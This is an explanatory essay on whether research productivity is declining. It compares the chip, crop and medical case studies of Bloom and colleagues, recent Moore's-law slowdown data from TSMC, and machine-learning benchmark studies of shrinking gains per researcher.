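# Whether machine-learning progress has slowed per unit of effort, and how the case studies compare with broader measures of innovation

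## What progress per unit of research effort means

Economists who study innovation have long asked whether a field that keeps up its pace only by hiring more and more researchers has in some sense slowed down. Computer chips are the standard example. For decades, manufacturers doubled the number of transistors on a chip every couple of years, but the research effort behind each doubling kept rising, so the percentage gain per researcher fell sharply. The same question now arises for machine learning, in which programs learn a task from data instead of following hand-written rules.

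Determining whether machine-learning progress has slowed per unit of effort requires a measure of progress, a measure of effort and a rule that relates the two. Each involves choices, some of which change the answer.

### Measuring progress

Progress in machine learning is usually measured with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed test set with a scoring rule. For example, a program might have to label ten thousand photographs and be scored by the share it labels correctly. Since every team faces the same test, anyone can track the field's progress by plotting the best score published up to each date.

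Turning a measure of progress into a growth rate is hard. A score that tops out at 100% cannot rise by a fixed percentage forever. A program that goes from 90% to 95% correct has raised its accuracy by under 6% but halved its errors, so its growth rate depends on which measure is used. In *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods from the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) note that it is often unclear whether a data series, its logarithm or its exponential best represents technology. Their rule of thumb is to pick the version for which exponentially growing effort should eventually produce exponential growth.

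Erdil and colleagues describe two common ways to measure progress in machine learning. Some researchers hold a benchmark score fixed and track how much less computation a program needs to reach it. Others fit a statistical model to many results and estimate average software efficiency. Erdil and colleagues call neither completely satisfactory. An improvement can save more computation in a large program than in a small one, and the computation needed to beat a narrow benchmark can become small while the amount needed for a broader one falls less.

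For whole economies, the usual proxy for technology is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined inputs such as labour and capital. If a country's output rises by 3% in a year and its combined inputs rise by 2%, TFP has risen by about 1%. Statisticians can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate its growth by subtracting input growth from output growth. The result includes measurement errors and the effects of changes unrelated to discovery, such as workers moving from badly run firms to better ones. The uncertainty can be very large. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of China's TFP growth from 1978 to 2004. One is 3.6% a year, and the other, which starts from a higher figure for Chinese output in 1978, is roughly zero.

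### Measuring effort

Research takes instruments, materials and computers as well as people, so a head count of researchers misses part of the effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the study at the centre of this debate, instead counts "effective" researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, or how many people the budget could hire. Suppose a skilled worker costs $200,000 a year. A laboratory that spends $10 million a year on staff and $30 million on machines employs 50 people but counts as 200 effective researchers.

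Dividing research spending by a skilled wage, rather than by a price index, keeps wage growth from looking like a decline in research productivity. Suppose a laboratory of 100 people improves a product by 10% a year, and research never gets harder for them. In a growing economy, skilled wages rise faster than prices. If they outpace prices by 2% a year, they double in real terms in about 35 years. The same 100 people then cost twice as much in inflation-adjusted money, because the laboratory has to match what they could earn elsewhere, and the improvement per dollar halves. An analyst who used a price index would therefore find a decline even under constant returns, where the same number of people always produces the same proportional gain. Dividing by the wage gives 100 effective researchers at the start and 35 years later, and so no decline.

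Adjusting research budgets for wages may still overstate growth in effort. When a field expands quickly, new recruits may be less productive than existing researchers, in which case doubling the wage-adjusted budget less than doubles real effort. Erdil and colleagues raise this point, drawing on work by Ekerdt and Wu. Where it holds, part of any measured fall in productivity comes from overcounting effort.

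They also point out that the measured decline depends on whose effort is counted. For computer chess, one could count only the people who work on the leading programs, or everyone researching game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing. Two analysts with the same record of progress can therefore report very different declines in progress per unit of effort, and the one who counts the narrower group will report the steeper decline. The same problem arises in machine learning, where one could count the specialists on a single benchmark or the whole profession.

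### Research productivity and the equation behind it

Research productivity is the growth rate of the level of technology (A) divided by research effort (S). This definition measures progress proportionally, a choice that critics dispute. A 35% improvement counts the same whether a chip started with a thousand transistors or a billion.

A fall in this ratio can have more than one cause. To separate them, economists use an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of progress from research effort and the level of technology already reached. The general form is

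growth rate of A = a × S^λ × A^(−β)

where a is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) sets the size of the duplication effect, which economists also call "standing on toes". This is the loss in output per researcher when more people work on the same problems at once. If λ = 1, there is no loss, and doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If λ = 0.75, doubling them multiplies progress by about 1.7, because some of them are pursuing the same result. A meta-analysis summarised by Erdil and colleagues found fairly strong duplication effects.

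The exponent β (beta) sets the knowledge effect, which is how much past discoveries change the ease of making new ones. If β is positive, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. A tenfold advance in technology cuts the growth that a given team can produce by a bit over a third if β = 0.2, and by nine tenths if β = 1.

Past discoveries can still help research when β is positive. If β is between 0 and 1, a team of fixed size adds a larger absolute amount to technology each year because it builds on earlier work ("standing on shoulders"). But that amount grows more slowly than the level of technology, so the percentage gain shrinks. The absolute amount shrinks too only if β exceeds 1. At β = 0, past discoveries help just enough to keep the team's percentage gain constant, and below 0 they help enough to make it rise over time.

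Dividing both sides of the equation by S gives research productivity as a × S^(λ−1) × A^(−β). This stays constant regardless of effort and technology only if λ is 1 and β is 0.

Bloom and colleagues take λ = 1 as their starting assumption, so the whole decline shows up as a positive β. In an appendix to the 2017 working paper that preceded their article, they repeated the calculation with λ = 0.75. The rates of decline shrank by about a quarter, but research productivity still clearly fell in nearly every case. Duplication of that size therefore explains some of the fall but not most of it. Bloom and colleagues also allow for causes that appear in neither exponent. Established firms may have shifted towards "defensive" research that protects their market position, and cuts in basic research may have hurt all the research that builds on it. A falling ratio by itself is not enough to distinguish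 these causes from discoveries becoming harder to make.

Estimating λ and β separately takes more data than most fields have. The equation has three unknowns, so estimating them requires at least four observations of A, even without noise. Erdil and colleagues report that, in practice, often none of the available measures of effort fits the record of progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference (λ = 0).

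Many analysts therefore settle for the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, known as the returns to research effort. It has a convenient shortcut. If technology and effort both grow at steady rates, the right-hand side of the equation has to stay constant over time, which requires λ × (growth rate of S) = β × (growth rate of A). It follows that

r = (growth rate of A) ÷ (growth rate of S).

An r of 2 means that technology doubles twice for every doubling of effort. The shortcut works best when both series grow exponentially. It is still a fair approximation if effort always rises and λ is large enough, but it can be badly misleading when λ is small.

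### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical field starts with 1,000 effective researchers. Research effort grows by 7% a year, while the field's technology keeps improving by 35% a year. The numbers are invented but not far from those for computer chips, and all rates compound continuously to keep the arithmetic simple.

A field might improve by 35% a year while its number of researchers grows by 7% a year. If it starts with 1,000 researchers, its research productivity is 35 percentage points of growth per thousand researchers. After ten years it has about 2,000 researchers, and the figure is about 17. After twenty years it has about 4,000, and the figure is below 9. Research productivity falls by 7% a year and halves in about ten years. Yet r, the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, is 35 ÷ 7 = 5. Each doubling of effort comes with five doublings of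 technology, a 32-fold improvement, which is more than most industries achieve.

Suppose instead that the same field stops hiring in year 0 and keeps its original 1,000 people. With r = 5 and no duplication effect (λ = 1), β is 0.2, and progress slows steadily under the equation, to about 21% a year after ten years and 15% after twenty. But research productivity falls by less over the first ten years than when the field keeps hiring, because technology advances less and so uses up fewer of the easy gains. The field's r is still 5, since λ and β have not changed, but the shortcut fails here because effort is not growing.

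If a slower field's effort grows by 4% a year and its technology by a steady 1%, r is only 0.25, meaning that technology gains a quarter of a doubling each time effort doubles. The field's research productivity still looks healthier, because it takes about 17 years to halve instead of ten.

| Invented field | Growth of effort per year | Progress in year 0 | Progress in year 10 | Research productivity in year 10 (year 0 = 100) | r |
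|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast field, still hiring | 7% | 35% | 35% | 50 | 5 |
| Fast field, hiring frozen | 0% | 35% | 21% | 59 | 5 |
| Slow field | 4% | 1% | 1% | 67 | 0.25 |

Falling research productivity, slower progress and low returns to effort are three different things. The field with the steepest fall in productivity is the only one that kept its pace of progress, and its returns to effort are twenty times those of the field with the smallest fall. Bloom and colleagues explain that research productivity in the chip industry fell quickly because demand for better chips rapidly drew in research effort, even though diminishing returns were milder than in the economy as a whole.

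The example also shows that a field with a positive β can hold its pace only as long as research effort keeps growing. If effort grows more slowly, progress slows too, after a delay. Bloom and colleagues suggest that something like this may have contributed to the worldwide slowdown in productivity growth in the years before they wrote.

### Why growth economists wanted the test

Constant research productivity is an important special case in economic theory. Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) attributed technological change to deliberate investment in research, and concluded that a country's stock of human capital, roughly its supply of trained people, determines its rate of growth. Jones's *Growth* (1998), a short review of such models, reduces this one and its close relatives to a single relationship in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number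 of researchers (λ = 1 and β = 0).

If the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, a subsidy that permanently moves people into research raises the growth rate permanently. Growth should also speed up whenever the number of researchers rises, and with a steadily growing population the growth rate should itself grow exponentially. But the number of scientists and engineers in American research and development rose about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, and growth in income per person showed no comparable rise.

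Charles Jones, who later co-wrote the 2020 study with Bloom, argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that evidence from industrialised countries contradicts the predicted acceleration, and he proposed a modified version of Romer's model. His change amounts to letting β be positive (he writes the exponent as φ, which equals 1 − β). With λ = 1, long-run growth in technology then equals the population growth rate divided by β. If the population grows by 1% a year and β is 0.5, technology grows by 2% a year. A research subsidy still makes people richer by raising the level of technology, but it no longer changes the long-run growth rate. If the population stops growing, exponential growth in income per person eventually stops too.

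Several economists disliked those conclusions and looked for another explanation of why growth stayed flat while research rose. Young (1995), in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, pointed to product variety, using contraceptives as an example. A larger market supports more kinds of contraceptive, and if each kind needs its own continued improvement, total research rises without any one kind improving faster. In such models, the number of product lines grows in proportion to the population, so the number of researchers per line stays the same. Romer's assumption can then hold within each line, and policy can again affect long-run growth.

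Jones objects that the number of product lines has to grow in exact proportion to population. If it grows more slowly, each line gains researchers and growth accelerates. If it grows faster, each line loses researchers, progress within the lines fades away, and long-run growth comes to depend on population growth, as in his own model. The objection is strong in theory, but, as Jones acknowledges, it does not settle which parameter values hold in the real world.

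National totals do little to distinguish these accounts, because total research rises and growth stays roughly flat in both. Studies of individual fields matter because the accounts differ over what happens within a single product line. Young's account could still be right if research productivity is constant there, but a decline would mean that Romer's assumption fails even where the product-variety models need it to hold.

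### Three views of the decline

Bloom and colleagues hold that the decline is real and general. In their 2020 article, they report that research effort is rising substantially while research productivity is falling sharply across industries, products and firms. When research productivity falls, an economy can keep growing at the same rate only by putting ever more effort into research. On this view, the case studies and the national figures are both evidence of the decline.

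Other writers attribute the decline to definitions and measurement. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the 2020 study's working paper, grants that ideas get harder to find under the study's specification but asks why that specification should be the standard. Someone who counts progress in absolute amounts may find no decline in the same data. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues wrote a longer critique of the study and included its four authors' response as an appendix.

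The decline within fields may also not reflect research as a whole. Researchers may open new fields as old ones become less productive, and a study that follows a single product over forty years would miss the new ones. Product-variety models give this view some support, although their standard form holds productivity constant within each line. Bloom and colleagues describe a version in which research productivity could fall in every existing line yet stay constant in the creation of new ones, provided that all the growth in research effort went into improving existing lines. They think this is unlikely because they know of no growth model in which the number of people working on new products stays fixed as the population grows, but they leave the question to later research.

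## The case from chips, crops and medicine

Product-variety models require research productivity to stay constant within each product line. Bloom and colleagues tested this by tracking computer chips, farm crops and medical treatments over several decades, choosing fields with long records of both progress and research effort. They found that in almost every case, the same percentage gain took far more researchers at the end of the period than at the start.

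### Computer chips

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years, as *Silicon-based Josephson junction field-effect transistors enabling cryogenic logic and quantum technologies* (2025) recounts. He expected the growth to come from both smaller components and larger chips. The industry kept to the two-year forecast, now known as Moore's law, for decades. From 1971 to 2014, transistor counts grew at a continuously compounded rate of about 35% a year, a more than three-million-fold increase overall.

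Bloom and colleagues estimate that it took 18 times as many effective researchers to keep transistor counts doubling at the same pace in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell by about 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years. Since transistor counts grew about five times as fast as research effort, r is about 5 and β about 0.2.

To measure effort, Bloom and colleagues added up the research budgets of some 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, and divided the total by the average income of male American graduates. Many of these companies, such as IBM and Toshiba, also do research unrelated to chips, so they used patents to separate out the relevant research, as they explain in their *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019). If a fifth of a company's patents were in the international patent class for semiconductors, they counted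 a fifth of its research budget.

They applied this rule in two ways. The narrow measure scales down every company's budget by its share of semiconductor patents. The broad measure counts the whole budget of specialists such as Intel and scales down only the budgets of conglomerates. Estimates of the fall in research productivity range from 8-fold (narrow) to 26-fold (broad). Every version shows a decline, but its size is uncertain by a factor of three.

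Counting only Intel and AMD gives a fall of about 350-fold, but this is misleading because Intel was a young company in 1971 and its research budget started from almost nothing. The count also leaves out work by other companies, much of which was already under way when Intel was small. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, describes how Intel could keep pace with Moore's law only because these companies developed the materials and manufacturing equipment.

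Transistor counts are also an incomplete measure of what chip research achieves. Engineers also work on power consumption, reliability and manufacturing yield, and if a growing share of research went to those goals, productivity measured by transistor counts would appear to fall. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with TFP growth in the American semiconductor industry, which reflects a wider range of improvements. They smoothed the TFP series and compared it with research done five years earlier, to allow for the delay between a discovery and its use. By this measure, research productivity fell 5- to 13-fold.

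Part of that range depends on whether to count research by equipment makers, and Bloom and colleagues report results both ways. If a chipmaker pays the full value of a better machine, the benefit appears in the equipment industry's productivity, and Bloom and colleagues see a case for leaving that research out. If the machine is worth more than its price, some of the benefit appears in chipmaking productivity instead, and the research should be counted.

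The wage used to convert budgets into researchers could also bias the result. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, so average graduate pay rises more slowly than pay for a given level of skill. Dividing research budgets by average graduate pay would then overstate the growth of research effort. Bloom and colleagues checked this by adding one percentage point a year to wage growth. The annual fall in chip research productivity shrank from 6.8% to 5.8%, which reduces the total decline from 18-fold to about 12-fold. Using GDP per person instead of graduate pay gave an annual fall of 5.6%.

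They name two other errors that could exaggerate the decline. One is that chipmakers may have benefited from spillovers, which are research done elsewhere and not counted in their own budgets. If physicists and materials scientists contributed more in the 1970s than they did later, chip firms would seem to have become less productive when they had only lost outside help. But if outside contributions grew, the true decline is larger than the measured one.

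The other possible error is that company accounts miss some early research, such as work by firms that never sold shares to the public. That would understate the initial research effort and overstate its growth. If the true number of researchers in 1971 was double the measured one, the 18-fold decline becomes 9-fold. The decline would disappear only if the data missed 17 out of every 18 researchers who worked on chips in 1971 and none in 2014. Undercounting could therefore explain a good part of the measured fall but is unlikely to explain all of it. Critics have also recalculated the chip figure by changing the definition of progress.

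### Moore's law since 2014

In the data used by Bloom and colleagues, the chip industry kept up its pace by adding researchers. It has since slowed. Transistor density (transistors per unit of area) still doubled about every two years until about 2017, according to *Silicon-based Josephson junction field-effect transistors enabling cryogenic logic and quantum technologies*, although the last chip generations of that period took longer to develop because manufacturing had become more complex.

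The chip industry calls each generation of its manufacturing process a node. Names such as "3nm" no longer describe the size of any particular part. A new node used to arrive about every two years and roughly double transistor density. By the early 2020s, new nodes were taking longer and bringing smaller gains. Gwennap reported in *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expected to ship 3nm chips three years after 5nm ones, and that density improved less than at earlier nodes.

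TSMC is a good guide to the current frontier. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* cites estimates by the analysis firm TechInsights of about 313 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's 2nm process, 238 million for Intel's competing process and 231 million for Samsung's. These figures depend on the assumed mix of circuits, but TSMC's lead is large.

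Yeap and Lin of TSMC report that the 2nm process raises chip density by just over 15% compared with the previous node, which they describe as a full-node benefit. TSMC began volume production of 2nm chips in late 2025, about two years after the version of 3nm used in the comparison. Density therefore grew by about 7% a year, whereas at the old pace it would have doubled over those two years.

The next full node, A14, will improve on this only slightly. TSMC plans to start volume production in 2028 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production*). When the company first presented A14, it promised 20% more logic density than 2nm (Engadget, *TSMC shows off 1.4nm chip tech that will appear in future iPhones*). Its more recent figures range from 22% to 25% (Hardwareluxx, *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*). A 25% gain between late 2025 and some point in 2028 is 7% to 10% a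 year, so density would take seven to ten years to double.

SRAM, the fast memory that takes up much of a processor's area, has started to shrink again after a pause. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reports that SRAM cells in the second version of TSMC's 3nm process were no smaller than in its 5nm process. They shrank by about a sixth at 2nm, and TSMC expects its A14 process to fit 28% more memory per unit of area, which would be its largest gain in several nodes but still far less than a doubling.

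Chip research has become more expensive. TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements* show that it spent 246 billion New Taiwan dollars (about 8 billion US dollars) on research and development in 2025. This was 21% more than in 2024, and skilled wages rose much more slowly by any plausible measure. Revenue grew even faster than research spending, so research stayed at around 7% of sales or slightly below. TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026) reports that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors it now takes five to seven years to develop a node such as A14, build the factories and reach mass production.

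TSMC's budget in one boom year is weak evidence about the whole industry, and the company spends part of it on things other than density. But industry analysts describe the same pattern. In *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) write that density, power use and cost now improve very slowly, and that very large research efforts produce small gains. Hutcheson (2025), who defended Moore's law for more than 40 years, argues in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* that it is now dead because making a transistor smaller no longer makes it cheaper. The cost of processing each square centimetre of silicon is rising faster than the number of transistors that fit on it.

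Manufacturers can still put more transistors into a product by using more silicon. TSMC, for example, plans to offer stacks of two A14 chips from 2029. Total transistor counts can therefore grow faster than density, but much of the extra growth comes from using more material rather than using it more efficiently.

The slowdown is also sharper than expected from the earlier data. With β at 0.2 and a fixed number of researchers, chip technology would have to improve about a thousandfold before annual progress fell to a quarter of its former rate. Even at the old pace, it would have improved only about 45-fold from 2014 to 2025. Yet growth in density has fallen from around 35% a year to 10% or less, and there is no sign that research effort has shrunk. Either the difficulty of finding gains has risen faster than before, perhaps because transistors are nearing physical limits, or researchers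 have turned to other goals. In both cases, each percentage gain in chip density now takes more research than it did in 2014.

A new material could in principle start the process again, and some laboratories are building processors from semiconductors only a few atoms thick. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026), a review of this work, reports that the first such processor, in 2017, had 115 transistors and that transistor counts have since grown roughly in line with Moore's law. But these processors have only now matched the transistor count of Intel's first commercial processor, and they run about 100 times slower than silicon chips of that size.

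### Crops

Crops allow a cleaner comparison over time than most manufactured goods, because an ear of corn has changed much less since the 1960s than a telephone has. Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the average US yield per acre planted for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. Bad weather can cut a single year's harvest sharply, so they smoothed the yields and averaged growth over five-year periods. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015.

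They also defined research effort in two ways. The narrower definition includes only research to improve seeds through breeding or genetic engineering. The wider one adds research on protecting and maintaining crops, such as research on pesticides. Both cover public and private research in the United States.

| Crop | Change in research productivity per year, seed research only | Change per year, seed research plus crop protection |
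|---|---|---|
| Corn | −9.9% | −6.2% |
| Soybeans | −7.3% | −4.4% |
| Cotton | −3.4% | +1.3% |
| Wheat | −6.1% | −3.3% |

These rates cover the years from 1969 to 2009. For corn, research productivity fell about 50-fold if only seed research is counted, and about 12-fold if crop protection is included. Seed research on corn grew more than twentyfold. The 50-fold fall is larger than that because the percentage growth of corn yields also slowed.

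Cotton is the exception, with research productivity rising by 1.3% a year when crop protection is included, or by about two thirds over the 40 years. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a summary of research on this question, notes that cotton and wheat both had long periods when research effort barely changed and yields grew steadily. Declining research productivity is therefore a strong tendency in these data, but a field can avoid it for decades.

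The figures for crop research are rougher than they look. Because private companies did not report every year how they divided their spending among crops, Bloom and colleagues had each crop's share of private seed research for only eight years between 1960 and 2001. They filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between those years. For private research on crop protection they had no direct breakdown by crop, so they averaged three indirect indicators, including each crop's share of pesticide sales. The cotton result depends on that estimate, as do the milder declines for the other three crops in the last column of the table.

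A more basic objection is that yield is only one goal of crop research. A corn plant that resists pests may produce no more grain, but it saves the farmer money on pesticide. A plant that tolerates drought helps only in dry years. If research has moved towards goals like these, measuring it by yields understates its productivity.

*Innovation gets (mostly) harder* accepts the point but doubts that it can explain so large a change. Research effort on corn rose 6- to 20-fold, depending on the definition. For true productivity to have stayed constant, the share of that research aimed at yield would have had to fall by 83% to 95%. The share of chip research aimed at fitting more transistors on a chip would have had to fall from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015. Some shift towards other goals is likely, but one of that size would mean that companies had nearly abandoned the goals they advertised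 most.

Agricultural total factor productivity provides a further check because it includes savings on pesticides and other inputs. Bloom and colleagues compared its growth with American agricultural research from 1970 to 2007 and found that research productivity fell by 3.7% a year, or about 4-fold. Using worldwide research from 1980 to 2010, they found a decline of 5.5% a year, or about 5-fold. These declines are still large, though smaller than the steepest ones for single crops, as one would expect if some research had moved away from yield.

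The crop results also depend less than the chip result on measuring progress in percentages. Corn yields only about doubled, so the 50-fold decline in progress per researcher is still about 25-fold when progress is measured in bushels. The decline in chips appears only in percentage terms, because each researcher came to add far more transistors than before.

### Disease and new drugs

For medicine, Bloom and colleagues looked at deaths from all cancers combined, from breast cancer and from heart disease. Research budgets are hard to assign to one disease, since a discovery about one illness often helps to treat others, so the researchers instead counted scientific publications on each disease in PubMed, the main database of medical research. A second count included only publications on clinical trials, in which doctors test treatments on patients.

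The medical case study measured progress in years of life saved. In a simplified example, suppose a disease kills 300 of every 100,000 people each year, and the death rate falls by 1%. Three people then survive who would otherwise have died. If each lives another ten years, the improvement saves 30 years of life. With 3,000 publications on the disease that year, research productivity is 0.01 years of life per publication.

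Medical progress is measured in absolute terms, which makes constant research productivity an easier standard to meet than it is for chips and crops, but productivity still fell.

| Disease | Period | Change in years of life saved per publication, per year | Change in years saved per clinical trial, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | under −1% | between −5% and −6% |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | about −6% | about −10% |
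| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | about −4% | about −7% |

These averages cover a rise in productivity until the mid-1980s, when new publications and trials saved more years of life than earlier ones, and a decline after that. For all cancers together, the early rise in years saved per publication offset most of the later fall. A study that began in 1985 would have found a much steeper decline, and one that ended in 1985 would have found that medical research was getting easier.

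Publications and trials are weaker measures of effort than spending. If scientists now divide the same work among more papers, years of life saved per paper will fall even if research has not become harder. Death rates also change for reasons other than medical research, such as a fall in smoking. The results for disease therefore support the case from chips and crops but would not be enough on their own.

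For new drugs, Bloom and colleagues measured progress in absolute terms, as they did for disease. They counted the "new molecular entities" that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year, which are drugs based on compounds it has not approved before in any version. Annual approvals showed little trend for decades. For research effort, they used the research budgets of the member companies of the American pharmaceutical industry's trade association, again divided by graduate pay.

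Research effort rose 9-fold between 1970 and 2014. The number of new drugs per unit of effort fell 11-fold by 2007, then roughly doubled by 2014, partly because approvals were unusually high that year. The decline over the whole period was 5-fold.

A count of drug approvals gives a minor treatment the same weight as a breakthrough, so Bloom and colleagues rely more on the disease results. Only two or three of the drugs approved in a typical year become commercial successes. The decline may also have causes other than a shortage of good ideas. Bloom and colleagues cite Akcigit and Liu, who suggest that companies increasingly repeat each other's failed research because they do not learn about those failures. In the idea production function, this would be a duplication effect, and better sharing of failed results could reverse some of it.

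## The case from machine-learning benchmarks

Bloom and colleagues did not include machine learning among their cases. Tamay Besiroglu studied it in a master's dissertation, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). He compared progress on 93 benchmarks with the number of researchers in each sub-field. Most of the benchmarks came from computer vision, in which programs interpret images, and from language processing. Others tested machine learning on graphs, which are networks such as the bonds between atoms in a molecule.

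### Effort and progress in three sub-fields

What's New Under the Sun explains that Besiroglu measured research effort by counting the different authors who published on each topic. His data came from Web of Science, a database of journal articles, and arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. He measured progress with widely accepted benchmarks, including 56 measures for computer vision alone.

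The number of researchers in computer vision rose about tenfold. If each had contributed as much as before, the field would have advanced about ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. Besiroglu found no visible speed-up in computer vision, language processing or machine learning on graphs.

He then fitted an idea production function to each sub-field. Research productivity fell by between 4% and 26% a year, depending on the sub-field and the version of the model. At the slowest rate it halves in about 17 years, and at the fastest in about 2.3.

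Research productivity in computer chips fell by 6.8% a year, which is near the slow end of that range. Besiroglu's results all show a decline in machine learning, but they don't establish whether it was slower than the chip industry's or several times faster.

### Crowding and past discoveries

Bloom and colleagues assumed λ = 1 and so attributed the whole decline to β. Besiroglu estimated both exponents and found that past discoveries made new ones easier (β below 1), but that a strong duplication effect outweighed this.

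In a hypothetical case where effort grows tenfold, the pace of progress stays the same and λ is 0.3, progress per researcher falls tenfold. Duplication alone accounts for a fivefold fall, so growing difficulty has to explain only a further halving.

The difference is smaller for the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues put β for American TFP at about 3.1, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a β of 2.4 with λ set at 0.75.

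As in drug research, unreported failures may cause some of the duplication. *Position* (2024) calls on machine-learning researchers to publish negative results and argues that teams waste computing power on experiments that others have already tried. It cites a count in which monthly machine-learning publications doubled about every 23 months and passed 4,000 in 2023. More papers do not prove more repetition, but unreported failures are a plausible reason why a field could grow tenfold without speeding up.

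### Scores near the ceiling

A benchmark can show falling research productivity even when research is not getting harder, because no program can score above 100%. Suppose a team of fixed size removes a fifth of a program's remaining errors every year. In the first year, accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, a proportional gain of 20%. In the fifth, it rises from 79.5% to 83.6%, a gain of about 5%. Measured by proportional gains in accuracy, the team's productivity has fallen by almost three quarters in four years, although it removes errors at the same rate as before. The last errors may also be harder to remove, because some pictures are unreadable and some answer keys are wrong.

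Besiroglu therefore calculated a counterfactual in which scores become no harder to improve as they approach perfect. Some of the decline remained, and that part cannot come from the ceiling on scores.

Later work on a larger set of benchmarks also found shrinking gains after adjusting for the ceiling. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied how much each new record improves on the one before. They collected 1,552 improvements made up to November 2021 on 435 benchmarks from Papers with Code, a website that listed the best published results.

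They measured each improvement in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. On this scale, going from 90% to 95% correct counts as much as going from 50% to 68%, so a program near 100% gets more credit for each percentage point. The best way to scale scores is disputed, but this choice makes it harder to attribute shrinking gains to scores approaching 100%.

Even so, the gains shrank. Across 254 benchmarks with at least four records each, the size of the *n*th improvement roughly followed a power law, falling in proportion to *n* raised to a fixed power, −0.57. The second improvement was typically about two thirds the size of the first, and the tenth about a quarter.

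To test the formula, Erdil and Sevilla left out the last improvement on every benchmark and tried to predict it from the others. The average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement at all. But a rival formula, in which each improvement is smaller than the last by a fixed percentage, did almost as well, with an average error of 10.8%. The longest record had only 13 improvements, too few to tell the two curves apart. The evidence that gains shrink is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they follow a power law. *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Epoch AI's summary of the study, acknowledges that the evidence for a power law is not definitive.

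The exponent is also a clue to how close the benchmarks were to their ceilings. If improvements shrink more slowly than 1/n, they add up without limit and the error rate can keep falling towards zero, but if they shrink faster, their total is finite and progress stops short of a perfect score. Speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game in the shortest time, has an exponent of −0.93, close to the dividing line of −1. Machine learning's exponent was −0.57, so its improvements shrank much more slowly than 1/n.

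*Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* concludes that most of the benchmarks were still far from the lowest error any program could achieve. In its model, about one improvement in fifty is ten times as large as recent ones. If most of these benchmarks still had room for improvement in 2021, limits on performance are unlikely to explain all of the decline in Besiroglu's slightly earlier data. The same extrapolation would be unsafe for later years, because most test sets probably contain some errors that no program can remove, and improvements should shrink faster once scores get close to that limit.

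### Why a count of records is not a count of effort

The study of records does not measure effort, so the shrinking improvements between records don't establish that research productivity has fallen. It orders improvements by the number of earlier records, which leaves out attempts that failed to set one.

Suppose ten teams work on a benchmark and together set one record a year. Later, a hundred teams work on it and still set one record a year. Each record could improve on the last by exactly as much as if the number of teams had stayed at ten, even though the effort per record has risen tenfold.

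Record sizes also depend on how often researchers publish. If teams announce five small improvements in a year instead of one large one, each record is smaller, but benchmark performance improves by the same amount. With an exponent of −0.57, progress in log-odds would stay steady if the total number of records grew about fivefold whenever the time since the first record doubled, which could happen for a while in a fast-growing field. Shrinking improvements are therefore compatible with steady or even accelerating progress.

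Erdil and Sevilla considered whether a form of the idea production function could explain the pattern. When players first take up a game, they may have far more effort available than its early records require. Improvements would then follow a power law until the surplus ran out, and would shrink faster afterwards. But the equation fitted the speedrunning records poorly, and they doubt that it is the right explanation. They could not test it in a comparable way for machine learning, where the series are much shorter.

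### People and computing power

Author counts include people who never set a record, but unlike the effective researchers of Bloom and colleagues, they leave out machines.

The omission is serious for deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, which became the dominant method in machine learning during the 2010s. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) estimated an idea production function for two computer-vision tasks with computing power as a separate input, using data on 151 models published between 2012 and 2021. They estimated the human capital behind each model from its authors' publication histories, so that experienced teams counted for more than teams of beginners.

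Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates imply that research done with deep learning by a firm in a competitive market would be about five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering. In 2020, American universities spent only around 6% of their science and engineering research budgets on equipment. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite evidence that the computation used to train milestone models had doubled about every six months since deep learning took off.

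Total effort therefore probably grew faster than the number of authors. If so, the dissertation understates how far progress per unit of total effort fell. It also credits authors with gains that came from larger machines.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, estimate a much larger role for people. They combined 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets into one index of the state of the art, and compared this and other measures with the US stock of computing power and the number of US computer scientists and systems analysts. In their model, output rises by about 8% with 10% more people and by about 2% with 10% more computing power.

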